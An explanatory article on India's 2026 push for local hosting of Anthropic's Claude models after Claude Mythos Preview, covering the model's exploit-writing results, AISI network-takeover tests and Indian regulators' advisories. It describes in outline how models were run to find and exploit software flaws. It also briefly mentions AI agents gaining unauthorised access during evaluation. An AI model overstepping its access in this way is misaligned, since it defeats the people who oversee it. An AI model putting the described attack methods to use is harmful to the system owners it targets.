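# India's push to have advanced AI models such as Claude Mythos hosted in the country

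## Claude Mythos and what it means to host a model in a country

In May 2026 Indian officials asked Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models, to run its models on servers in India. They argued that banks, telecom operators and government offices could not safely rely on a system subject to another country's laws, according to Business Today's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos triggers call for sovereign AI infrastructure in India* (2026), which drew on a Moneycontrol report citing unnamed officials. The request was a response to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had announced a month earlier and withheld from the public because it was skilled at breaking into software.

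### What Mythos Preview can do

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose language model, and Anthropic did not train it specifically for hacking. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the technical account Anthropic published with the announcement on 7 April, attributes the model's hacking ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working unsupervised. If this explanation is right, other developers will produce models with similar abilities just by making them better at programming.

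Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that a break-in requires a weakness in a program and an exploit, which is a way to use that weakness to crash the machine or run the attacker's code on it. Earlier Claude models were decent at finding weaknesses but very poor at exploiting them. Anthropic measured the change using weaknesses in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, all of which Mozilla, Firefox's maker, had fixed in the next version. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model, produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

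In another of the company's tests, the models made one attempt at each of about 7,000 entry points into roughly a thousand open-source projects. The team graded the worst crash on a scale from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (complete control of the program). Opus 4.6's highest grade was a 3, which it reached once, while Mythos Preview reached 5 on ten fully patched programs.

The team used a simple procedure. They put a program and its source code in a sealed container with no internet connection and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a security hole. The model read the code, guessed where a mistake might be, ran the program to test the guess, and either wrote a bug report or gave up. Many copies worked at once on different files, starting with those most likely to contain mistakes, and a final copy judged whether each report was real and important enough to pursue.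 A thousand such runs over OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. One was a 27-year-old mistake that let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it remotely. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked the model for exploits in the evening and had working ones by morning.

The headline claim of thousands of serious flaws calls for some caution. When it was announced, software makers had fixed fewer than 1 per cent of them, so Anthropic described only a handful and outsiders could not check the rest. The model itself rated their severity. Contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the rating in 89 per cent of cases, which offers some reassurance. Not every well-known find was dangerous. Automated tools had run one faulty line in FFmpeg, a widely used video library,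 five million times without detecting the problem, but Carlini and colleagues themselves think an attacker would struggle to do much with it. Epoch AI, which combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, still judged Mythos Preview a major advance in writing exploits.

The better outside evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. It tested the model on "capture the flag" puzzles, which involve breaking into a small target to retrieve a hidden string. No model could complete the expert-level puzzles before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Because such puzzles test one skill at a time, AISI had also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to explore and fully take over, about 20 hours' work for a human. Mythos Preview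 completed the takeover in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. No earlier model completed it, and Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps.

That network was small and weakly defended, nobody was monitoring it for intruders, and the model started with access to it. AISI therefore would not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. This may give Indian banks only limited comfort, because they cannot patch quickly. They can hardly take their systems offline to do so, according to Outlook Business' *India Wants Anthropic's AI Models To Be Hosted Locally Amid Cybersecurity Fears* (2026).

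The April figures were soon out of date. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview took over the same network in 6 of 10 attempts. It also solved a second network, which had defeated the earlier version, in 3 of 10 attempts. By December, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards switched off, could break into a hardened network where AISI had planted no way in. It succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

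### Who got access in April

Anthropic held the model back mostly because of timing. Carlini and colleagues expect tools like it to favour defenders in the long run, as earlier bug-hunting software did, but they thought attackers might benefit first if developers released them carelessly. Anthropic told Axios that it would not release the model publicly until it had safeguards to control the most dangerous capabilities (*Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, 2026).

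Meanwhile, Anthropic gave some defenders a head start. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme that let selected organisations use Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws in their own software and in open-source code. The twelve organisations named at launch were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Palo Alto Networks and Anthropic itself. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, which the announcement did not name, also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

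None of the named members was Indian. ThePrint's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos* (2026) found no Indian bank, government agency or telecom operator in the programme that spring, though by June there were reports of Indian access.

Members could use the model through Anthropic's own service or the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but they did not receive a copy of it. ThePrint cites a Bloomberg report that unauthorised users still gained access through an outside vendor's systems on the day of the announcement. Anthropic said it had found no evidence of effects on its own systems beyond that vendor's environment.

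Mythos Preview was the first model in the Mythos line. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) names Mythos 5 as its successor, and by October the company was offering Mythos 5.1 to security professionals who passed its checks.

### One request, from a clerk's screen and back

Hosting a model such as Claude Mythos in India does not stop someone elsewhere from using one to attack an Indian bank. For this reason, an industry expert who spoke anonymously to ThePrint thought a sovereign model was irrelevant. The targets are ordinary banking software and operating systems, so in the expert's view vendors should attack their own products and patch vulnerabilities as fast as a model can find them. Location matters when an Indian organisation wants to use a foreign model itself, because of the data it has to send to the model.

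Suppose a bank clerk in Pune asks an AI assistant to summarise a customer's loan file. The bank's software fetches the file from the bank's database. A legal duty to store such data in the country is called data localisation. The software adds the file to the clerk's question, encrypts both and sends them to an endpoint, the network address where an AI service accepts requests. The endpoint's operator then passes the request to a data centre with free capacity, which may be outside India.

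The machine there decrypts the text, because the model in an ordinary service cannot work on encrypted input, and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then runs inference, the computation that turns a request into an answer. The chips hold the model's weights, the billions of numbers that the developer set through training. They combine the weights with the tokens in a long series of multiplications and additions to calculate a probability for every possible next token. The system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

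The encrypted answer returns to Pune a few seconds after the clerk asked. Producing the summary does not change the model's weights, so they do not store the customer's debts. The operator may delete the text at once or keep it in logs for billing or for spotting abuse.

A bank can therefore truthfully say that it stores its customer records in India, even if it briefly sends a file abroad each time a clerk asks the model about one. Business Standard's *From data localisation to AI localisation* (2026) also distinguishes storage from inference, and treats inference inside the country as one of several layers of sovereignty. With Mythos, the data would be more sensitive than a loan file. A bank that wants the model to check its software has to send the source code, and the model returns a list of vulnerabilities that nobody has fixed yet.

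### Four hosting arrangements

The officials wanted what is called "sovereign hosting", a loose term for quite different set-ups. The four relevant to India differ in who can read the data, who can switch the service off, and whose courts have power over the operator.

*Data stored in India but processed abroad* gives India the least control. Outlook Business describes an option of this type that OpenAI introduced in May 2025, which let customers store data on Indian servers while inference still ran overseas. The operator's machines abroad receive each request in readable form, and its staff can read it if the company's rules and technical controls allow. The company can switch the service off, and its government can order it to. Its home courts have full power over it. An Indian court has power over the bank and any local subsidiary of the operator, but little power over a machine in another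 country.

With *inference in India on a foreign company's cloud*, the loan file stays in the country. Amazon's India service for Claude works this way, on capacity that Anthropic rents, as Lakshmi T (2026) notes in *Explained*. The machines that decrypt the file still belong to an American company, so whether anyone there can read it depends more on contracts and engineering than on geography. Amazon can turn the service off, Anthropic can withdraw a model from it, and the US government can pressure both companies. In June 2026 Anthropic disabled Mythos 5 and another leading model, Fable 5, for all customers after a US order barred foreign nationals from using them, The Wire reported. The order applied to users by nationality, so hosting the models on Indian servers would not have kept either one available to Indians.

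When an American company hosts a model in India, Indian courts have jurisdiction over the data centre and the local subsidiary, and US courts still have jurisdiction over the parent company. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, a valid US order can require an American provider to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad.

One of Business Today's unnamed sources suggested running inference on a government-approved or Indian-run cloud as the alternative to hosting within India's borders. A government-approved cloud may still belong to a foreign company, whose home courts and government keep their authority over it, and approval adds only the conditions that Indian officials attach. If an Indian company runs the cloud, its machines handle the readable text, and Indian courts have the main authority over the operator.

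Even then, the model's developer is still foreign. It can end the licence or stop supplying new versions, and its government can tell it to do either. The service could stop the same day unless the Indian operator has the weights in a form it can run without the developer's help. Developers of closed models have a commercial reason to refuse to provide them. Anthropic has a stronger reason to refuse for a model it thought too dangerous to release, because a thief who copied the weights could run the model without safeguards.

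With *weights held and run under Indian control*, nobody abroad can switch the model off. Sarvam, a Bengaluru company, released open models of 30 billion and 105 billion parameters (roughly, weights) in 2026, and an Indian bank could also download an open model from abroad, such as one from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Only the operator, which may be the bank itself, can read the requests, and it answers to Indian courts. A foreign developer cannot recall a copy that is already on an Indian machine, but it can withhold the next version, and a foreign government can restrict chip sales. The drawback is that the models are less capable. Sarvam's are nowhere near Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*.

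The officials' wording in May specified servers in India or an approved cloud. An American company could satisfy it by running an American model in a Mumbai data centre. It did not require anyone in India to hold the model's weights.

An Indian firm's regulator partly decides how much more than that the firm needs. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) leads on AI policy and took part in the talks with Anthropic. The Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In) is the national agency for cybersecurity incidents and issues warnings about new threats. The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, regulates banks and payment systems, and the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) regulates the securities markets, including brokers. The Department of Telecommunications oversees the telecom operators. By early May, the government had asked these operators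 to assess how ready they were for an attack with a model like Mythos.

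## The request to Anthropic in May 2026

The Indian government's first public response to Mythos Preview was to tell banks to tighten their security. Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman and IT Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw met the heads of the commercial banks on 23 April, two days after Bloomberg reported that outsiders had gained access to Mythos through a vendor. That report added to the alarm, according to Vision IAS's *FM Sitharaman assesses Mythos risk on banking sector* (2026), a press digest for civil service candidates.

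*Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman, IT Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw chair meeting* (News On AIR, 2026), the state broadcaster's account, lists Sitharaman's instructions, none of which concerns where an AI model runs. She told banks to hire the best security specialists available, report anything suspicious to CERT-In immediately, and protect customers' data and money before an attack came. She also wanted banks and CERT-In to share threat intelligence in real time, and asked the Indian Banks' Association to build a joint mechanism for responding to threats.

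The next day, while opening a State Bank of India (SBI) office in Pune, Sitharaman said the government had formed a panel to assess the risks from Mythos and propose ways to reduce them. C S Setty, who chairs both SBI and the banks' association, would lead it. She said banks would spend the following weeks working out where to invest and how to use AI against the threat, PTI reported (ThePrint's *Govt forms panel under SBI chief Setty to assess Mythos-related risks* (2026)). She also conceded that little was known about Mythos and that very few people had tried it.

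The government had to ask Anthropic for more information. Officials held talks at the company's American headquarters and separately with the US government, mainly about getting Indian companies access to the model, according to Free Press Journal's *India In Talks With US, Anthropic To Get Mythos' Early Access*, which cited an Economic Times story. Kaur's *India Flags AI Safety Concerns in Talks With Anthropic Over ‘Mythos’ System* (2026) reports that by 29 April MeitY had also asked Anthropic how Mythos worked and what safeguards it had.

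Anthropic's India team met officials from the Finance Ministry, MeitY and CERT-In online before 8 May. One official told Moneycontrol, an Indian business news site, that the meetings were "exploratory interactions" about the maturity of the model, the scale of the threat and the safeguards it would need. Moneycontrol's sources added that the meetings were "not about policy formulation". According to Business Today, the government initially wanted to know whether Anthropic was overstating its case, which was a sensible question because outsiders could check so few of the company's findings.

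### What Moneycontrol reported

Moneycontrol reported around 8 May that the government wanted "sovereign hosting" of Anthropic's models. Outlook Business reported the officials' position that AI systems used in banking, telecom and critical infrastructure cannot run on infrastructure abroad. It added that Anthropic had given no assurance about hosting in India.

Business Today reported the most specific version of the demand. Its source, identified only as "another person", said that government offices and financial firms could use advanced models safely only if the models ran in India or on a secure, government-approved cloud. This person may not have been an official.

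The Free Press Journal, a Mumbai newspaper, published a third retelling, with a broader demand. The three versions differ as follows.

| Retelling | What India wanted | Reasons | Binding rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Today | Anthropic's models on servers in India or on a government-approved cloud | National security, data protection, compliance, jurisdiction | The meetings were not about making policy |
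| Outlook Business | Sovereign hosting of Claude models for banking, telecom and critical infrastructure | Jurisdiction, compliance, national security | No mention |
| Free Press Journal | Storage, processing and AI infrastructure in India, perhaps with an Indian partner | Cybersecurity, privacy, national security, oversight | Officials were examining stricter requirements |

All three outlets relied on the same Moneycontrol report, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The hosting request rests on anonymous sources. The talks are better supported, because Sitharaman said publicly that MeitY was dealing with the US government, Anthropic and companies testing the model, according to Outlook Business' *Why India Is Seeking Access to Anthropic’s Mythos Despite Security Concerns*.

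It is also unclear which models the officials meant. Business Today and Outlook Business refer to Anthropic's models in general, while the Free Press Journal says the discussions involved deploying Mythos. The difference matters because Indian companies were already using ordinary Claude models, and a bank had practical reasons to want those hosted nearby. If officials wanted Mythos Preview on Indian servers, they were setting terms for a model Anthropic had not offered to any Indian bank or agency.

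### How a request became "stricter rules"

By 9 May, a news summary described India as rolling out "stricter rules". The most likely source is a line like the one in the Free Press Journal, which reported that officials were examining whether the deployment of Mythos should follow stricter localisation and security requirements. Leaving out "examining whether" would make a proposal under consideration look like a rule. It isn't certain that the mistake happened this way, but none of the three retellings describes a rule already in force.

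Business Today wrote that, amid growing concern, the government "is not planning to strengthen its local control" over powerful AI in crucial sectors. The sentence makes sense only if "not" is a misprint for "now", an error that may have added to the confusion. Even with that correction, the sentence describes only a plan.

The government probably had some policy in mind. According to Outlook Business, it was considering a wider response in late April because it expected more companies to build models like Mythos and did not want to favour any one of them. MeitY had also set up a group to coordinate AI policy and an expert committee to advise it, Vision IAS notes. But there is no known order requiring companies to host AI models in India, and neither the government nor Anthropic appears to have publicly confirmed or denied the request.

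Later statements fit this reading. In June TechRepublic's *India’s Sovereign AI Push Runs Into US Model Access Limits* described Indian banks and telecom operators as still debating compliance and dependence on foreign vendors. In July S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at MeitY, confirmed that India was talking to Anthropic and the US authorities, but the talks were about access to Mythos, and the obstacle was American export restrictions (*India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026), from the news agency IANS). In October Business Standard reported that companies in regulated industries, as they adopted AI, were increasingly interested in where models process data and not only in where it is stored.

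### The officials' reasons

One of the four reasons is *jurisdiction*. Suppose a customer of the bank in Pune claims that its AI assistant leaked his loan file. An Indian court can order the bank to hand over its own records, but if the AI provider keeps its logs in the United States, the court would usually have to seek them through the American authorities, which is slow. If the machines are in Mumbai, the court can give orders to a local operator with staff and property in India.

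This is a real gain, but under the CLOUD Act American courts can still order an American operator to hand over the data. Preventing this would require a non-American operator.

Compliance was probably the most important reason for companies. Many Indian sectors could not use Claude effectively because Anthropic was not processing their data in India, according to Open's *The Indianisation of Anthropic*. Anthropic evidently saw the same problem. When it announced in August that Claude would soon run on Amazon's servers in India, it presented the service as a way for businesses such as banks and insurers to serve their customers with certainty, NDTV reported.

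As an argument about danger, though, compliance is circular, because India writes the rules its banks must follow. If those rules already barred a bank from sending certain data abroad, the bank had to obey them whatever Anthropic did, and if they allowed it, the officials needed another reason to object. Compliance does explain why a bank's lawyers might turn down a foreign service when the rules are unclear, since processing the data locally avoids the question of whether it may leave the country.

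For ordinary work, data protection is a weaker argument for hosting the models in India than it seems. A careless employee, a stolen password or a vendor with poor security can expose a loan file as easily in Mumbai as in Oregon.

Banks can also reduce what they send. Jaishiv Prakash, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, recommends in Entrepreneur India's *Mythos is Coming to India* that they keep customer data in a private environment and give the model only the minimum it needs. Masking hides the sensitive parts of a record. Tokenisation here means replacing a value such as an account number with a meaningless stand-in, which the bank swaps back when it receives the model's answer. The clerk in Pune would lose very little, because a model can summarise a loan without the borrower's name.

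This works much less well for Mythos, because a bank that disguised or withheld parts of its source code might also hide the mistake it wanted the model to find. So the officials' worry about data is most justified for Mythos, the only model they could not yet use.

*National security* covers at least two different fears, and the coverage in May tended to run them together.

### Attackers abroad and data sent abroad

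One fear was that somebody would use a model like Mythos to attack Indian systems. Kazim Rizvi, founder of the think tank The Dialogue, told ThePrint how this could happen. India's public digital systems are closely connected. They include Aadhaar, the national identity system, and the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which handles more than 18 billion transactions a month. Rizvi argued that a model could find moderate flaws across several connected systems within hours, so an attacker would not need one catastrophic flaw in Aadhaar. The model could then combine weaknesses in how different payment platforms check a user's identity or limit the number of requests.

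Hosting Claude in Mumbai would not reduce this threat. The attacker might use stolen access to Mythos, a rival company's model or an open model on his own machines, and India's rules about which servers its banks may use do not apply to him.

Finding and repairing flaws sooner does help. The average time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first confirmed use in an attack fell from 2.3 years in 2019 to less than a day in 2026, according to Cloud Security Alliance figures cited by ThePrint. Sitharaman's instructions in April and CERT-In's advisory three days later both addressed this problem, and the advisory called for critical patches within 24 hours. Bloomberg Government's *Mythos Risk Prompts India to Test for Financial Software Flaws* (2026) reported that by late May companies including Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services were testing their own software for weaknesses that Mythos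 might exploit.

According to Outlook Business, Mythos-class models could probe UPI for vulnerabilities, and Indian banks cannot patch quickly. These risks make patching more important, but Outlook Business concludes that they make sovereign data hosting more important, without explaining why. If anything, hosting Mythos in more countries would slightly increase the danger from attackers, since each additional data centre that holds the weights is another place to steal them from.

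The officials may have been clearer about this than the coverage was. According to Business Today, Moneycontrol reported that the concern had shifted from cybersecurity to sovereignty. That would fit the order of events. In April, ministers asked how banks could survive an attack, and by May officials were considering the terms on which Indian institutions might use such a model themselves.

This second fear, about sending sensitive material to a foreign system, does depend on where the model is hosted. Until a bank repairs the flaws that a model has found in its code, the list of them is valuable to any foreign intelligence service. A government able to compel the AI provider might obtain that list without breaking into any system.

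No published evidence suggests that the US government has obtained an Indian bank's data from Anthropic in this way. The concern is about what it could do, and governments commonly plan for such possibilities. The remedy in the May report would only partly address this concern, because an American company could still run the servers in India or the government-approved cloud, and the officials apparently did not specify who the operator should be. The Free Press Journal reports that they were also considering whether foreign AI companies should work with Indian firms or local cloud providers. That comes closer to the problem because it raises the question of who runs the servers.

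### What can be said for the request

The officials could reply that the two fears are connected. If a bank is not allowed to send its source code abroad, or is afraid to, it cannot use the best available tool for finding its own flaws. On their view, hosting the tool in India would let the bank repair its software before an attacker found the same flaws.

The logic is sound, but it depends on Anthropic providing Mythos, and in May access to the model was scarcer than local hosting. Free Press Journal's *Claude Gets A Local Home In India* reported that when Anthropic did begin serving models from India, it listed Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 as supported. Those models could still help a bank check its code, but they are not the ones that had caused the alarm.

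Indian authorities believed that local hosting would give them more regulatory control over advanced AI, according to the Free Press Journal. They had some grounds for this, because inspectors could check whether requests stay in India, how long the operator keeps its logs and who has permission to read them. Visiting a data centre would tell inspectors almost nothing about how a model behaves, since the weights on a disk look much the same whether the model is safe or not. After an incident, however, investigators could preserve evidence quickly, and a company with a local operation would have something to lose if it ignored them.

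India could get some of that control without moving any servers. Its regulators already supervise the banks and can forbid them to buy an AI service unless the contract allows audits and prompt reporting of incidents. This puts pressure on the provider through its customers, so its strength depends on how much the provider wants Indian customers.

Anthropic had good reason to want Indian customers. India was its second-largest market, and its annualised revenue from Claude there had doubled since October 2025, The Next Web reported in June. Although India made up only 5.8 per cent of Anthropic's customer base in 2025, according to Lakshmi T, its banks, telecom operators and government agencies are large customers, and the government could plausibly influence whether all of them bought Claude. A quiet request carried little risk and left room to negotiate. A binding rule, issued while India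 was also asking for access to Mythos, might have cut Indian firms off from foreign models before there was a local service to replace them.

It is unclear whether the officials' pressure worked. About three months after the Moneycontrol report, Anthropic announced that Claude would run on Amazon's servers in India, but it had considered storing client data in Indian data centres before Mythos was public. *Anthropic May Store User Data in India as Local Claude Usage Surges*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, summarises an Economic Times report that the company was weighing this while still planning its Bengaluru office, which opened in early 2026. The officials may have hastened a decision that Anthropic had commercial reasons to make anyway.

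India also had leverage only over Anthropic. It could offer the company customers in return for local servers, but Anthropic could not promise that the US government would let it keep serving them, as the US order in June showed.

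## The advisories and proposals of spring 2026

While officials were asking Anthropic for servers in India, the country's regulators were writing to the firms they supervise about AI-assisted hacking. CERT-In, the RBI, SEBI and a commodity clearing house issued six notices between 26 April and 1 June, telling firms to patch faster, watch their networks more closely and control how staff use AI. None of the notices is known to require that an AI model run in India.

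### CERT-In's warning of 26 April

CERT-In published its advisory, CIAD-2026-0020, three days after ministers met the heads of the banks. According to Zee Business' *CERT-In flags ‘high-severity’ AI cyber risks amid Claude Mythos concerns*, the agency named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as models that could find flaws, write exploits and carry out multi-stage attacks without human help.

Most of the advice was ordinary security practice with a shorter deadline. CERT-In wanted organisations to fix critical flaws within 24 hours, because attackers with AI might exploit a flaw within hours of its discovery. It recommended a "zero trust" design, in which the network checks every request for access, even one from a machine already inside. It also recommended rehearsing for several large attacks at once and dividing networks into small zones, so that an intruder in one cannot easily reach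 the others.

The agency gave separate advice to individuals and small firms. It told small firms to turn on automatic updates and consider hiring an outside security service. Dhanam Online's *AI cyber threat alert* also lists a warning to small firms against deploying unverified AI tools. A firm could follow that advice with a model hosted anywhere. Neither news account mentions a hosting requirement, and reporters would probably have noticed one while Mythos was front-page news.

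### What the RBI told banks

The RBI wrote to the banks the next day and to the non-bank companies that run payment systems on 1 June. KPMG's *RBI advisory on AI-ACT&RS* (2026) summarises the text clause by clause. Six clauses deal with attackers who use AI, and another thirteen deal with the AI that banks use themselves.

Under those thirteen clauses, the bank in Pune would have to list its important AI systems and make someone responsible for each. If the clerk's assistant were among them, the bank would have to log its prompts and answers and keep a fallback in case the service stopped. It would also have to assess the risks of relying on the company that supplies the model. An AI agent with access to the bank's systems would count as a privileged user, so the bank would have to limit the agent's access to what the task needs and review that access periodically.

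The clause most relevant to Mythos is in the part about attackers. According to KPMG's summary, banks may use AI tools for cybersecurity and IT work only through approved and controlled arrangements, with safeguards that match the sensitivity of the data. They also need controls to stop data leaking through external or public AI tools. A bank that wanted Mythos to examine its source code would have to meet both conditions. KPMG lists no requirement that the tool run in India, so a foreign service with a strict contract and good logging might pass, and hosting in India might not be enough on its own.

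The newsletter All About Fintech (2026) describes a more demanding document, which required every regulated entity to submit a board-approved assessment of the gaps in its defences by 30 June, with a dated plan for closing them. KPMG's summary, also from June, does not mention this deadline, so the newsletter is the only source for it. If the newsletter is correct, the RBI was doing more than giving advice, because it could easily see which banks had filed nothing.

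The newsletter also says the RBI expected firms to test their defences by attacking them with capable AI models. KPMG mentions simulated attacks but does not say that AI should carry them out. Such an expectation would have been hard to reconcile with a ban on models hosted abroad, since Anthropic did not yet serve Claude from India.

In June the RBI met banks to ask how they protected their AI agents and the models they bought from others. Banking executives said the meetings were meant to check readiness and would not immediately lead to orders, according to The Mainstream's *RBI reviews AI cyber risks with banks amid rising security concerns*. Deputy Governor Swaminathan J said that once access to Mythos opened up, the RBI would consult the government and other regulators on how to use it (Free Press Journal's *RBI says it is prepared for cybersecurity threats from Mythos AI*).

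### SEBI's circular and the clearing house

SEBI, the securities regulator, named Mythos in the subject line of its 5 May circular, *Advisory on Emerging Advanced Artificial Intelligence (AI) Tools for Vulnerability Detection* (2026). SEBI addressed the circular to nineteen categories of firm, from stock exchanges to investment advisers. It mainly feared that such tools would let attackers find and exploit existing flaws quickly and on a large scale. Because market firms depend on one another's systems, a break-in at one could spread to the rest.

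SEBI had already formed a task force called cyber-suraksha.ai (*suraksha* is Hindi for security). Its members come from the exchanges, other central market institutions, large share registrars and other regulated firms. They are to devise a common strategy against AI-related risks, share intelligence about threats, report serious incidents quickly and review the security of outside software suppliers. SEBI drew up the circular's ten-point annex after a meeting of this group.

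The annex is mostly about maintenance. Firms should install the latest patches immediately. If no patch exists, they can consider "virtual patching", which blocks incoming attacks without changing the faulty program. They should keep an up-to-date list of their APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data, and accept connections only from approved parties. Security staff should look into low-priority alerts as well as urgent ones. Eligible firms that have not joined the market's shared monitoring centre, set up by the exchanges NSE and BSE, have to do so faster.

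Two of the ten points conflict. SEBI wants patches installed at once, but it also wants full documentation, an impact analysis, a structured review and rigorous testing for every change to a system, however minor. A broker with a small IT team will struggle to do both. These checks are reasonable, since a bad patch can stop trading just as an attack can, but they limit how much protection faster patching can offer against attacks that use a model like Mythos.

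SEBI told firms to look for flaws with suitable AI tools where possible, and to prepare a long-term plan for AI that detects attacks and responds to them autonomously. The annex does not mention hosting, and SEBI did not specify whose AI firms should use or where it should run, though it listed data confidentiality among its concerns. It also told firms to read the advisory together with its older circulars, so any existing duty about the location of data still applied.

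Two days later, National Commodity Clearing Limited (NCCL), a clearing house for commodity trades, issued its own circular. According to *Fortifying the Digital Frontier* (Dalvi, 2026), NCCL asked its clearing members to note SEBI's advisory and read it with SEBI's other circulars. Dalvi reports no separate demand from NCCL about hosting.

The insurance regulator and the Department of Telecommunications are not known to have published comparable notices on Mythos.

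### CERT-In's longer guide

A month after its first warning, CERT-In published a 38-page guide, *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (2026). It replaced the single 24-hour target with deadlines that depend on the flaw and the system. If attackers are already using a flaw and it affects an internet-facing or especially valuable system, the organisation should patch it, reduce the danger or isolate the system within 12 hours "where feasible". The deadline is one day for externally exposed critical flaws and for internal-system flaws that attackers are known to exploit, three days for other critical flaws in valuable internal systems, and five days for high-severity flaws.

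These times are very short for banks, which already struggle to patch quickly. All About Fintech adds that small banks often run old systems that their suppliers no longer actively support. Where no patch is available, CERT-In suggests isolating the system, restricting access or turning off the affected feature. But its timetable for the whole programme is only 60 days, with the most urgent work in the first week.

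The guide also covers organisations' own use of AI. CERT-In advises them to restrict uploading sensitive information to public AI services, check how suppliers handle data, and have people approve critical actions. The guide does not distinguish between services in India and services abroad.

CERT-In also recommends contingency arrangements for AI suppliers that an organisation critically depends on. When Anthropic disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 less than three weeks later, a bank with a second supplier could have kept working.

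### How far an advisory binds

The word "advisory" covers documents of quite different legal strength. Much depends on the power behind each one.

| Notice | Addressed to | Legal power |
|---|---|---|
| CERT-In advisory, 26 April | Organisations, small firms, individuals | Section 70B of the Information Technology Act |
| RBI advisories, 27 April and 1 June | Banks, then non-bank payment operators | The RBI's role as supervisor; KPMG cites no section |
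| SEBI circular, 5 May | Nineteen categories of securities firm | Section 11(1) of the SEBI Act |
| NCCL circular, 7 May | NCCL's clearing members | Passes on SEBI's circular |
| CERT-In Blueprint, 25 May | Organisations in general | Section 70B of the Information Technology Act |

Section 70B lets CERT-In publish guidelines and advisories, and also issue directions, which are compulsory. The law firm JSA's *Indian Computer Emergency Response Team issues blueprint for reducing exposure* (2026) treats the May document as guidance, not binding regulation. CERT-In calls the document's deadlines "indicative" and encourages organisations to apply them according to risk, which supports this interpretation. But CERT-In also reminds firms in the document to report cyber incidents within six hours, and that duty is binding because it comes from directions issued in April 2022. Compliance officers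 therefore have to check which parts of the document restate binding directions.

The April advisory is also weaker than the 2022 directions, but companies can't safely ignore it. The law firm Khaitan & Co argues in *Frontier AI Risk Defence* that high-severity advisories increasingly serve as compliance benchmarks in practice, and says CERT-In has previously required organisations to show that they had followed relevant advisories. *Frontier AI and Cyber Risk* (Verma, 2026) calls the advisory soft law, which creates no direct liability but may influence what later counts as "reasonable security practice".

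Suppose a thief steals loan files from the bank in Pune through a flaw the bank had left open for a week after a patch came out. Missing CERT-In's 24-hour target would not by itself break the law. But a regulator deciding whether the bank had taken reasonable care could ask why it took seven days when CERT-In had recommended one. The bank would have to explain the delay, and it might have a good reason, such as the patch having failed in testing.

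SEBI's circular has a firmer basis because SEBI issued it under section 11(1) of its Act, which charges it with protecting investors and regulating the securities market. Dalvi concludes from this that the annex imposes enforceable obligations and that firms that ignore it risk enforcement proceedings. But Finsec Law's *SEBI Advisory on AI-Driven Vulnerabilities* treats the circular as essentially a reminder of duties that firms already had under SEBI's cybersecurity framework.

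Both readings can be right. If a firm already had to assess its risks and carry out audits, repeating that duty in connection with Mythos does not make it optional. SEBI says that exchanges "shall" direct their software suppliers to assess the risks from AI, but only that firms "may" include AI models in the scenarios they test, so Dalvi's reading fits the first instruction much better than the second.

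Law firms and consultancies also have a commercial reason to make new guidance sound demanding, because they sell help with compliance. Finsec Law's milder reading is therefore a little more persuasive, although the firm still advises clients to review their compliance.

The disagreement makes no practical difference to hosting, because SEBI's annex contains no hosting rule that brokers would have to follow even if the whole annex were enforceable.

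SEBI's *Cyber Suraksha*, a portal for market firms, lists further CERT-In advisories. One from October covers AI agents that gained unauthorised access while being evaluated, and the misuse of open-source agents against Indian systems. Another from November covers AI-driven attacks on financial firms by a group called Crafty Falcon. The portal lists no later SEBI circular on AI models.

### The RBI's binding rules of July

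On 31 July the Reserve Bank of India (2026) issued cybersecurity Directions for commercial banks under the Banking Regulation Act. They are binding, took effect immediately, and mostly set out what a bank "shall" do. A parallel set (Reserve Bank of India, 2026) covers payments banks.

None of the headings in the commercial banks' version refers to AI, but the rules on technology suppliers could apply to an AI service. They cover arrangements outside the RBI's separate Directions on outsourcing. A bank's contract with such a supplier must allow the bank to audit the supplier and the RBI to inspect it. The bank must also limit the risk of depending on a single supplier, and give RBI officials access to the information the bank uses even if the machines are elsewhere. These powers give the RBI part of the oversight that officials hoped to gain from local hosting.

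Paragraph 134 directs banks to follow the existing requirements on "geographical location of infrastructure and cross-border movement of data" and adds none of its own. The Reserve Bank of India lets foreign banks with Indian branches depart from many other paragraphs if they can justify it, but paragraph 134 is not on the list of exceptions.

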